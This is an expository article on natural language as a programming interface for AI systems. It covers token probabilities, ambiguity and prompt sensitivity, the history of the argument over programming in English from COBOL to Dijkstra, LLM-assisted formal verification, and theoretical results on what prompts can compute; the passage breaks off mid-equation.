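# Natural language as a programming interface for AI systems: ambiguity, prompt sensitivity and the limits of prompting

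## How a written instruction steers a language model

Prompting means controlling an AI system by writing to it in ordinary language. The system is usually a large language model, a neural network that continues text. The prompt is the text that the model receives at run time, including any instructions, examples and data. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), dates the practice to 2019. Before then, a developer who wanted software to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable had to collect labelled reviews and train a classifier on them. Now the developer can describe the task in a sentence and paste in the review.

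Prompts now do some of what program code used to do. A company may use a prompt to specify which subjects its customer-service assistant will discuss, or which files a coding assistant may change. English is an odd language for this because instructions can be ambiguous or incomplete, and a model's output can change when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. How text turns into behaviour determines how much control a prompt still gives, and what people lose when they cannot access the model's internals.

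### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, often with a space attached. Words in other languages are split more often. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens. Software replaces each token with an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers or more, and passes the embeddings through the layers of the network. The weights, which are numbers learned in training, determine how the network turns this input into output. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion weights.

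The network ends by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. A function called softmax turns the scores *u* into probabilities that sum to one:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ / τ)

Here τ is the temperature, a setting outside the weights. Jurafsky and Martin give a toy example with a four-token vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the tokens *all*, *the*, *your* and *that* have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At τ = 1 their probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probability of *all* rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 10 the four probabilities are almost equal. As τ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1 and decoding becomes greedy, which means the software always picks the likeliest token. At other settings the software samples, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. It then adds the token to the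 text, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats this until it draws a special token that ends the response.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across billions of words of web text, which doesn't by itself teach it to follow instructions. When researchers asked one early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it continued with a request to explain gravity to a six-year-old, a plausible next line in a list of exercises. Developers correct this by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes some or all of the model's weights. They train the model on many thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses, and later on judgements about which of two responses is better. After that, the likely continuation of an instruction is a response that carries it out. This tendency to follow instructions is statistical and encoded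 in the weights. It can be very strong, but no separate mechanism enforces it.

In a chat application, a company or developer usually places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's messages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the chat template, the code that joins them. The template takes a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant), and puts a special marker and the role's name before each message and a closing marker after it. At the end it adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The network therefore receives a company's rule and a customer's question in one flat sequence of tokens. If the rule prevails over the question, it does so because training has made text in that position, between those markers, count for more.

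A prompt changes a language model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its scores for possible next tokens, but it doesn't change the weights. Its effect ends with the conversation, so the system prompt has to be supplied again at the start of the next one.

### What a compiler does that a model does not

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, following a published definition of the programming language. If a bracket is missing, it stops and reports an error. If the code passes the checks, the definition determines what each statement does. Definitions can be incomplete. The C standard, for example, leaves the effect of some operations undefined, though programmers can look up most of them. Compilers apply the same strictness to code that resembles English. Programs in Inform 7, a language for writing interactive fiction, consist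 of statements that read like English sentences, but the compiler still rejects any sentence that falls outside its grammar.

A language model produces a probability distribution over continuations for any sequence of tokens that fits into its input, without first checking whether the sequence is well formed. The sequence can even contradict itself or break off halfway. Lambert's chat template is ordinary code that halts with an error if user and assistant messages do not alternate, but it does not check the wording inside a message. A model may reply that a request makes no sense, or ask what it means, but that reply is also a continuation to which the model assigns a probability. Jurafsky and Martin write that current models tend to avoid clarifying questions and so act on wrong assumptions about what the user wants.

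Because a written instruction has no fixed meaning, its results are also harder to check. A few lines of code can check whether a text has at least 500 words and no commas, but not whether a summary is fair. For requirements like fairness, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's answer is correct or meets a requirement. The judge gets its criteria from a prompt, so its verdicts can also vary with the prompt's wording.

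### One instruction and four sources of imprecision

Suppose an office assistant built on a language model has access to files and email, and a director tells it, "Summarise the reports and email the managers who missed the deadline by Friday."

The instruction "Email the managers who missed the deadline by Friday" is ambiguous because it has more than one meaning. "By Friday" can attach to "email" and set a time limit for the assistant. It can also attach to "missed the deadline" and help pick out the recipients, the managers who were late as of Friday, which leaves open when the email should go. If the instruction arrives on a Monday, the assistant can wait four days on the first reading, but on the second it has to check who was late as of last Friday. In a program, the date would appear either in the filter that selects managers or in the command that schedules the email, and its position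 would determine which meaning applies.

The director has also not said how long the summary should be, whether each report needs its own, or what the email should contain. A paragraph and ten pages would both satisfy the instruction. An instruction is underspecified when it leaves out a requirement, so that several inconsistent behaviours all satisfy it. The phrase "by Friday" is ambiguous rather than underspecified, because the director had one reading in mind and can say which. The director may not have an answer yet about the length, having never thought about it.

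Changing "email the managers" to "send an email to the managers", or spelling "Summarise" with a *z*, leaves the request and its ambiguity the same. But it changes the tokens, and with them the embeddings, the activations and, to some degree, the final probabilities. Compilers for most languages discard comments and extra spaces early on, so these cannot affect the result. Training pushes a model towards treating equivalent wordings alike, but nothing in the calculation guarantees it. Prompt sensitivity is change in a model's output when the wording or format of a prompt changes but its meaning does not. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) gives it as one reason why prompting only partly meets the demand for quick ways to adapt a model.

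Finally, the director could send the same words twice and get two different summaries, because the software draws tokens at random. In the toy case above, two independent runs produce the same next token about a third of the time at τ = 1 (0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08² ≈ 0.33) and about nine times in ten at τ = 0.1. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so a summary that opens with the late reports will continue differently from one that opens with the budget.

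Setting the temperature to zero generally does not make a model's answers repeatable on shared servers, even though it removes the random choice of tokens. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum matters. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ comes to 0 if the machine adds first, and to 0.1 if it subtracts first. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, whose size depends on traffic and affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. This changes the logits slightly, so the model can pick a different token when two are nearly tied. In models that write out long reasoning before they answer, an early change can grow into a different line of argument, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism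 in LLM Inference*. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates this accidental randomness from the intentional randomness of sampling, but a user who sees only that the answer has changed cannot tell which one caused it.

These four problems do not have the same remedy. A more careful director can remove the ambiguity by moving "by Friday" to the front of the sentence and fill one gap by adding "in 200 words", though this makes the prompt longer. Careful drafting does not remove prompt sensitivity or chance variation, because the new text is still one wording among many and the software still draws its output from a distribution. Anyone who wants to measure the effect of a rewording therefore has to run each version several times, since a single pair of outputs might differ by chance.

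### Means of control, in order of the access they need

Rewriting the prompt is only one way to influence a model, and most others require deeper access to the system. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by where they act. If *p*_θ(*x*) is the behaviour of a model with weights θ on an input *x*, a method can change the input, giving *p*_θ(σ(*x*)), or the weights, giving *p*_θ′(*x*). It can also change the model's internal state while it runs, giving *p*_θ^h(*x*), or the way software turns the probabilities into text, giving *d*(*p*_θ)(*x*).

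How much of this is available to a user depends first on who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them, so outsiders can use the model only through a product or a programming interface. Anyone can download, inspect and change the weights of an open-weight model. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) observes that the most powerful models are closed.

A hard prompt consists of ordinary tokens, as a person would type them. Using one requires only the ability to send text to the model. Its author can choose only from the tokens in the vocabulary, and therefore from a fixed set of embeddings.

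Besides temperature, sampling settings include top-*k* sampling, which restricts the draw to the *k* most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling, which restricts it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. These settings act after the network has finished its calculation, so they can make an assistant more predictable without giving it any information about Friday. Users can change them only if the provider allows it. GPT-5 did not let users set the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). Some providers also return the probabilities of the top few tokens, according to *Diff Mining* (2026), which doesn't change the output but lets a user see how close the second most likely token was to the first.

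A soft prompt is a set of learned vectors that take the place of token embeddings in a model's input. Their values can fall between or beyond those of real tokens' embeddings, so they need not match any words. Software finds the vectors by repeatedly computing gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would alter the output, and adjusting the numbers to improve the result. The model's weights don't change, but the method requires access to the input layer and gradients traced back through the whole network. For that reason, Ostermann and colleagues class it with efficient forms of fine-tuning, despite its name.

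Activation steering adds a vector to a model's internal state while it runs. It requires access to the model's internals but leaves the weights unchanged. In one common version, researchers run the model on pairs of texts that differ in a single trait, average the activations at one layer separately for the texts with and without the trait, and subtract the second average from the first: **v** = mean(**h**⁺) − mean(**h**⁻). In later runs they replace the state **h** at that layer with **h** + α**v**. Miehling and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user says. They set α to −10 at layer 15 of a small Llama 2 model, which pushes the state away from agreement. A prompt can only supply tokens, and the network's calculations determine how those tokens affect each layer. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) points out that steering lets the operator choose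 the direction, strength, layer and token position directly.

Fine-tuning and weight editing are both "weight-level interventions", meaning that they change the model's weights. Full fine-tuning may adjust every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less compute. It leaves a large weight matrix *W* unchanged and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it, *W*′ = *W* + *BA*. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, thin matrices of width 8 contain 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Weight editing changes particular weights, typically to alter a fact, without a full round of retraining. *Steer2Edit* (2026) lists the best-known techniques: ROME and MEMIT, which are based on an analysis of the network's mechanism, and MEND, which uses a second, trained editor.

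| Means of control | What it changes | What it requires | On a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt | Input text | Sending text | Yes |
| Sampling settings | The draw from the probabilities | Control of the sampling software | If the developer exposes them |
| Soft prompt | Input vectors | Input layer; gradients for learning | Only through a special interface |
| Activation steering | Internal state during a run | Reading and altering activations | Only through a special interface |
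| Fine-tuning | Weights, by training | Gradients and changeable weights | If the developer runs it as a service |
| Weight editing | Selected weights | Reading and changing weights | Only through a special interface |

Anyone with suitable hardware can use all six on an open-weight model. The order also roughly follows how long a change lasts. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes a continuum from volatile prompts through transient activation vectors to rigid weights. Ostermann and colleagues compare a run of the model to a path across a landscape, where a prompt changes the starting point, steering deflects the path, and fine-tuning reshapes the ground. Fine-tuning is hard to undo and can unintentionally damage other abilities.

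Fine-tuning is hard to rank by the level of access it requires. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) lists it under white-box access, meaning full access to the system, whereas black-box access only lets a user send inputs and read outputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places fine-tuning on custom data one level lower, under grey-box access, which gives a partial view of the internals. The classifications differ because fine-tuning can be done in two ways. People who hold the weights can train them directly, or a developer can train a closed model on a customer's examples and sell the use of the result while keeping the weights on its own servers. In the second case, the customer may be able to change the model's weights but not add vectors to its activations.

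Having a model's weights is still more powerful than weaker forms of access, because anyone with the weights can compute everything those forms provide. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains this for token probabilities. But a developer can keep the weights secret and still allow methods other than prompting. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes an interface that lets outsiders run any procedure on a model, including steering and editing, but prevents them from copying the weights. The developer of a closed model therefore largely decides whether outsiders can do more than prompt it.

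## The argument over programming in ordinary language

People who can only prompt a model rely on ordinary language to instruct it. Programmers argued in the 1960s about whether ordinary language could be used to program computers, and much of the current writing for and against prompting goes back to that argument.

### The case for English

Most programmers of the time wrote in notations that borrowed from algebra. In *The use of English as a programming language*, Jean Sammet (1966) made "a personal plea" for using English instead, or whatever language a person already spoke. Sammet had helped design the business language COBOL and approached the question through pragmatics, the study of a language's users and what the language means to them.

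In *Foundations of the case for natural-language programming*, Halpern (1967) complained of "easy antitheses between natural sloppiness and formal precision". Halpern doubted that a notation patterned on mathematics solved any pressing problem in practical programming, but also accused supporters of programming in English of spreading bad arguments. The doubt about mathematical notation has some force for business software, which mostly copies, sorts and compares records and rarely needs a formula more complex than hours times rate.

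COBOL (1960) had already tried part of the idea. A COBOL programmer writes `MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING PAY` where an algebraic language has `pay = hours * rate`. According to HOPL's *COBOL*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of programming languages, the designers wanted programs to be largely self-documenting. They replaced only a few symbols with words, mostly arithmetic ones, because other languages then already used English words for the rest. An accountant could follow a COBOL line without training, but writing one was harder because the compiler accepted only fixed sentence patterns. John McCarthy, who invented Lisp, compared the result to "a tank controlled by reins and spurs" in *Programming a computer in English* (1990).

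English-looking code can also mislead its readers, even when it has only one meaning. Most English speakers would read the COBOL condition `IF GRADE NOT = 1 OR 2` as a test for grades other than 1 and 2. COBOL defines it as "GRADE is not 1, or GRADE is not 2", which is true of every number, since no number equals both.

### How one sentence gets two meanings

In 1972, I. D. Hill argued in *Wouldn't It Be Nice If We Could Write Computer Programs in Ordinary English – Or Would It?* that English is too ambiguous for programming.

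A single word can make an instruction ambiguous. "Run the backup biweekly" can mean twice a week or every two weeks, which is either 104 or 26 backups a year. Grammar can also be ambiguous when every word is clear, as in "Delete old drafts and invoices". If "old" describes only the drafts, the instruction is to delete every invoice. Pronouns can have more than one possible referent. In "If the file matches the backup, delete it", "it" could mean the file or the backup.

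Quantifiers, words such as *every*, *some* and *no*, are harder to spot. "Every manager signed a report" can mean that each manager signed some report or other, or that there is a single report with all their signatures on it. Logicians call this an ambiguity of scope, because it depends on which quantifier governs the other. In logical notation, where ∀ stands for "for every", ∃ for "there is at least one", → for "if … then" and ∧ for "and", the two readings are:

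∀*m* (Manager(*m*) → ∃*r* (Report(*r*) ∧ Signed(*m*, *r*)))

∃*r* (Report(*r*) ∧ ∀*m* (Manager(*m*) → Signed(*m*, *r*)))

A programmer checking the records in Python would have to choose between the same two orders:

```
all(any(signed(m, r) for r in reports) for m in managers)
any(all(signed(m, r) for m in managers) for r in reports)
```

If Ana signed only the budget and Ben signed only the audit, the line that begins with `all` returns true and the line that begins with `any` returns false.

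People rarely notice that they are choosing between readings of a sentence. "Every guest received a key" and "Every guest crossed a bridge" have the same grammar, yet most readers picture many keys and one bridge. They rely on knowledge of hotels and rivers, which English grammar doesn't contain. A compiler for unrestricted English would therefore need knowledge of the world as well as a grammar, and in 1972 nobody could supply that knowledge.

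### Restricting English, or watching it run

Designers of controlled languages instead allowed each sentence only one interpretation. Attempto Controlled English, which researchers at the University of Zurich began developing in the 1990s, has a fixed rule for each kind of ambiguity. Word order determines scope, so "Every manager signs a report" always allows a different report for each manager. An author who means a single report has to write "There is a report that every manager signs." In "The assistant emails the manager with the report", the last three words always describe the emailing. For the other reading, the author writes "the manager that has the report". Software can then translate each sentence into one logical formula and draw conclusions from it. Readers need no training, but authors have to learn the rules, and a sentence that doesn't mean what its author intended can still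 look like good English.

Inform 7, a programming language for interactive fiction, benefits from a narrow subject. "The lamp is on the table" is a complete line of code that creates a lamp and a table and puts the lamp on the table. The stories consist mostly of rooms, objects and what people do with them, and English has short, settled ways of describing these. Authors can check the description of their world by reading it.

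*Toward Natural Language Computation* (Biermann and Ballard, 1980) describes a Duke University system that immediately carried out typed English commands on sample data shown on a screen. If the system misread a command, the user saw the wrong cells change and typed the command again. Once a sequence of commands worked, the user could name it and use it as a step in larger programs. This feedback catches only misreadings that show up on the sample. If the sample has only one manager, the two readings of "Every manager signed a report" give the same result, and the mistake appears later, on real records.

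### Dijkstra's objection

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who wanted programmers to derive their programs mathematically, thought that supporters of programming in English were wrong about where the difficulty lay. Dijkstra (1979), in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, begins with the old complaint that computers carry out instructions strictly, even when they contain obvious mistakes. Supporters of English hoped that a more sensible machine would take over part of the programmer's burden. Dijkstra answered that an interface does more than divide a fixed amount of work between person and machine. Communicating across it is also work, so changing the interface can leave both with more to do. English would clearly make the machine's job harder, and would not necessarily make the person's easier. Contracts in English, for example, run to many pages because lawyers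 have to rule out readings that the parties do not want.

His main evidence was the history of mathematics. Greek mathematics got stuck, he wrote, because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and Muslim algebra died when it went back to words after a timid attempt at symbols. Europe advanced once Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and later Boole had designed formal notations. A problem from al-Khwarizmi, the ninth-century mathematician whose book gave algebra its name, shows what he had in mind. A square and ten of its roots equal thirty-nine. The solution in words is to halve the number of roots, which gives five, multiply this by itself, add the result to thirty-nine to get sixty-four, take the root, which is eight, and subtract the five. The answer is three. In symbols:

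*x*² + 10*x* = 39
(*x* + 5)² = 64
*x* = 3 or *x* = −13

Each line follows from the one above by rules that anyone can check without knowing what *x* stands for, and the symbols also yield a negative solution that the recipe in words never reaches. Dijkstra made the general point that manipulations of a formal text need to satisfy only a few simple rules, which excludes many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in a native language.

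Dijkstra's account of the history of mathematics is too simple. Al-Khwarizmi wrote entirely in words, and algebraic symbols spread among North African mathematicians only centuries later, so Muslim algebra did not decline because it gave up symbols. The Greeks also made great progress in geometry without them. The history does show that notation helped mathematicians once they had it, but it gives weaker support to the idea that everyone who instructs a machine needs a notation too.

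The part of Dijkstra's essay that has aged best is his argument that the naturalness of a native language comes down to the ease of "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". For example, no set of targets can satisfy the instruction "Set targets so that every branch sells more than the average branch", though it sounds sensible and a manager could say it in a meeting without hearing an objection. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the branches' sales and *S* is their sum, the instruction requires *x*ᵢ > *S*/*n* for every branch. Adding up the *n* inequalities gives *S* > *S*, which is impossible.

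Dijkstra also imagined a world in which people had only ever been able to give computers instructions in their native languages. He guessed that computer science there would consist mainly of the "black art" of getting from ordinary language to a sufficiently well-defined formal system, and that this might take a few thousand years.

### An interpreter that guesses

Dijkstra ends the essay suspecting that machines programmed in Dutch or Swahili would be as hard to build as to use. Engineers have since built such machines. Wolfram (2010), in *Programming with Natural Language Is Actually Going to Work*, had once thought the idea hopeless, but changed his mind after the question-answering service Wolfram|Alpha handled free-form English far better than he had expected. In January 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that "the hottest new programming language is English", and in a 2025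 talk he described prompts as programs for a new kind of computer. Don Syme, who designed the programming language F#, concedes the most. In *On Natural Language Programming* (2025), he considers well-written prose sufficient for guiding computers repeatedly through useful tasks, and proposes a "Clarity Supremacy" to replace the supremacy of symbols. Haldar, in *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*, likewise thinks that Dijkstra's objection no longer holds.

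Supporters of programming in ordinary language have a point, because Dijkstra assumed a machine with no knowledge of what its instructions were about. To carry out the instruction "Delete the temporary files older than a month", a compiler would need definitions of *temporary*, *older* and *month*. A language model can supply all three from patterns in its training data. It might identify temporary files by names ending in .tmp, measure age from the date of last change, and treat a month as 30 days. People use the same kind of background knowledge to resolve ambiguous sentences, and it removes most of the drudgery that Dijkstra's opponents complained of.

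But the model fills the gaps with guesses. The user may have meant a calendar month, or may have a program that keeps unsaved work in .tmp files. Dijkstra saw real progress in high-level languages because they produced error messages for many silly mistakes that had led to wrong answers in machine code. A language model partly undoes this progress, because the missing definition that would have stopped a compiler now leads to a deletion unless the model first responds with a question. Computer scientists have proved that a suitable model can carry out any computation from a prompt, but this does not answer Dijkstra's objection, since he never denied that English could express a program.

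The defenders' stronger reply is that people guess too. When a client asks for "a monthly clean-up of temporary files", a programmer also has to interpret "monthly". Software projects have always begun with requirements in ordinary language, and using a formal language does not reveal what the client wanted. It does force the programmer to choose an interpretation, which stays in the code, where the client or another programmer can find it.

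A related question is whether English now counts as a programming language. The critic csmeyer, in *English Isn't a Programming Language*, defines a programming language by its syntax, which sets how words and symbols may be arranged, and its semantics, which determine what the computer should do with a correct program. Using English to get code from a language model doesn't give English either of these. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, takes a more useful view in *On the success of 'natural language programming'*, which treats plain speech as a medium for specifications. A specification describes what a program should do, and people can discuss and correct it before anything runs.

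### Writing code and carrying out a prompt

A shop tells a language model, "Refund customers who return an item within 30 days, unless it was on sale." The shop can use the model in two quite different ways.

It can ask for a program. The model might write:

```
if days_since_delivery <= 30 and not on_sale:
    refund(order)
```

The code shows the model's guesses. It counts from delivery, though the shop may have meant the date of purchase, and it includes the thirtieth day. A programmer can see both decisions, change either by editing a few characters, and run the code on returns made after 29, 30 and 31 days. Once the code is right, it treats every customer the same way, and rewording the original request does not affect it. The English was needed only to produce the code, and the program that runs is still the kind of formal text Dijkstra defended.

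The shop can instead give the instruction to the model as a system prompt and let it deal with customers directly. The model then interprets "within 30 days" anew in each conversation, and its interpretation can depend on how the customer writes and on random token sampling. The shop can send test messages and count the refunds, but the results cover only the conversations it tried. There is no line of code it can read to find out whether the thirtieth day counts. If the model explains a refusal, it generates the explanation the same way it generates any other answer, and the explanation doesn't guarantee that it will decide the next case the same way.

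There are good reasons to accept this. Nobody has managed to write down rules for telling an angry joke from a threat, or a damaged parcel from a disappointing one, and a model can often judge such cases well. The loss is greatest for instructions that a program could have carried out, like the refund rule. For these, a developer can use the model to extract the date and the item from the customer's message, and ordinary code to decide on the refund.

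Generated code can be read and tested, but users can also give up that advantage. In February 2025 Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for letting a model write software while the user accepts its changes and learns to "forget that the code even exists". Until someone reads or tests the code, the user knows no more about how it handles the thirtieth day than a shop owner who relies on a prompt.

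### Proving that code is right

Tests cover only the cases that someone ran. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a given property on every input, but it requires a specification in formal notation. In a later letter to colleagues, *In reply to comments*, Dijkstra called such a specification a "logical firewall" between two problems. The correctness problem is how to build a machine that meets the specification, and symbol manipulation can solve it. The pleasantness problem is whether a machine that meets the specification is the one people want, and for that Dijkstra recommended psychology and experiment.

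Until recently, proving software correct was usually too expensive. The proof for seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, took years of expert work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this. Even if a model writes nonsense, a small, trustworthy checking program can reject every invalid proof and make the model try again. Kleppmann added that the difficult part would then be the specification.

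Ten months later the first half of the prediction had largely come true. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the firm Theorem in which the company's model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to try to crash it. According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers converted these tests automatically into formal specifications. The proofs rule out a crash on any input below 64 megabytes, not only on the inputs a fuzz test tries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) specifies that they cover 239 test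 programs and hold within a model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system. During the project Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading structured text files.

OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives a figure of a billion. The checker verifies the proofs, so nobody has to read them, but people do have to read the property being proved. Here the property was that the software doesn't crash, which was unusually easy to state because it is desirable in nearly all software. A library that read every date in a file as 1 January could still satisfy it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with errors of this kind, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work.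 Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, and a prover can't check for them until someone has made the rule explicit.

### From what people want to what a prover checks

Even a trivial request takes some care to formalise. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list *a*, and call its result *r*. The condition *r* ≥ 0 is far too weak, since a program that always returns 0 meets it. Requiring *a*ᵢ ≤ *r* for every position *i* is better, but a program could still return the largest number plus one. The specification also has to say that *r* occurs in the list:

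(∀*i*: *a*ᵢ ≤ *r*) ∧ (∃*i*: *a*ᵢ = *r*)

Now the proof fails for an empty list, which contains nothing for *r* to equal. The English request did not mention empty lists, and its author probably had not thought of them. Here, formalising the request reveals the missing case before the program runs.

A verifier can show that a program does what was intended only if somebody writes a strong enough condition for it to check. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, tested this with Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier. Dafny programmers state what a piece of code must achieve in an "ensures" clause. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 solve 164 short exercises ten times each, using another group's published method. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any ensures clause, and 1.9% had one that referred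 to a separately defined specification, though a clause can be meaningful without doing so. For most of the accepted programs, "verified" meant roughly that the code was well formed and would finish. The example in the method's prompt also had no ensures clause, which may explain much of the result.

The researchers' own method rejects any program that lacks such a reference. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs on one set of exercises and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues show how a bad specification could cause such a failure, though they do not claim that one caused every failure. In their example, a specification named MaxCorrect accepts any non-negative number, so the verifier approves a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

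Researchers have for some time also tried having a language model write the specification. In *Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues used an older Claude model to derive formal properties from written requirements for nine control systems from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. But the specification is the one part of the process that the checker cannot check, so any wrong guesses the model makes there can go unnoticed.

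*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives several examples. Tolmach and Klaus both work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in arguing that experts are needed, but their examples are specific. In one, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of the paper that introduced the underlying algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real program.

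In another of their examples, a calculation includes a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. A model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, added the condition that *x* is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an AI agent that produced valid Lean for 89.5% of graduate-level statements but a faithful translation for only 60.5%.

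Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose during such translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve. Their claim is about methods that must work on every possible text, not about how often models mistranslate ordinary ones, and an author can always clear up an ambiguity by answering a question. Their practical example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in prose. The mismatch does not affect the theorem that Lean checked, but readers might wrongly assume that the check also supports the written proof.

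Some of these faults are easy to catch. A developer can turn a specification into a small program and run it on answers that are known to be right or wrong, which would have exposed MaxCorrect at once. Software can also look for assumptions that nothing satisfies. To find out whether a formal model matches existing code, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running both on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. All of these checks need a person who knows which answers are right and a requirement that somebody can state formally, such as the refund rule. A large part of what companies put into system prompts, such as "Be patient with upset customers", can't be stated that way.

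## What has been proved about the power of prompts

Theorists have proved that a prompt can make a suitable language model carry out any computation, but also that some very small tasks cannot be achieved with any prompt. The proofs are about transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention gives each token a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens available to it, with weights set by a softmax. A small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. A prompt can therefore influence later tokens only through attention, which is the source of several of the limits.

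### A transformer that runs any program

A function is computable if a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can calculate it. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that a single transformer of finite size can compute every computable function, each with its own prompt. A function's prompt is the same for every input, and inputs can have any length, so the prompt cannot simply list the answers.

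In the proof, the prompt is a program. Qiu and colleagues designed a simple machine with two tapes, A and B, that hold zeros and ones. Its instructions move along a tape, write a bit, jump to another instruction depending on the current bit, or halt. For example, five instructions flip the current bit on tape A:

```
0  if the bit on A is 1, go to 3
1  write 1 on A
2  halt
3  write 0 on A
4  halt
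```

They then chose the weights of Γ so that it carries out any such list one step at a time. Γ writes down each step, and by attending to this record it can work out what is on the tapes. The record is a form of chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. The proof needs the record because transformers that answer immediately cannot even tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The record isn't much longer than the computation itself, since a job that takes a Turing machine *t* steps takes Γ roughly *t* log *t* steps at most.

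Γ is a theoretical construction, and its prompts are closer to machine code than to English. But training can produce something similar. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on random programs in MicroPy, a simplified programming language that can express any computation. The model then ran programs written by people, including one for binary multiplication, but its input was still code, and it relied on software that kept its working text within a fixed length.

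The theorem also makes two assumptions about arithmetic that no real model satisfies. Γ calculates exactly, with numbers that need more digits as the input and the computation grow. And it uses hardmax in place of softmax, so all the attention goes to the token with the highest score.

Cui, Wei and He (2026) object in *Position* that proofs of this kind describe a family of ever larger models. A deployed model has fixed precision and a fixed context window, the largest number of tokens it can read at once. What it can compute therefore depends on how the software around it manages a full window. If the software replaces old text with a summary, the system has only a constant amount of memory, however long it runs. If it slides the window along and appends new tokens at the end, the memory can grow in proportion to the input. More elaborate schemes can make the system Turing-complete again.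 A tool that runs Python can do the same for any model, so a user can infer very little from Turing completeness alone about how well a model follows its prompt.

### Two examples that no soft prompt fits

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) constructed a transformer and proved that, with the right soft prompt, it can approximate any function whose output changes at a limited rate as its input changes. The transformer's weights in effect contain a long list of functions, and the prompt is an index number that picks one.

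They then asked what a soft prompt can do with a transformer not built for the purpose. For a transformer with one layer and a single attention head (one set of attention weights), they constructed two training examples that no soft prompt of any length can fit.

Both examples end in the same token, *x*₀, but begin with different ones. Let **c**₁ and **c**₂ be the attention outputs at *x*₀ in the two examples when there is no prompt. A soft prompt adds an average of its own, **p**. Since **p** depends only on the prompt and on *x*₀, it is the same vector in both examples. The attention outputs become

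λ₁**c**₁ + (1 − λ₁)**p**  and  λ₂**c**₂ + (1 − λ₂)**p**

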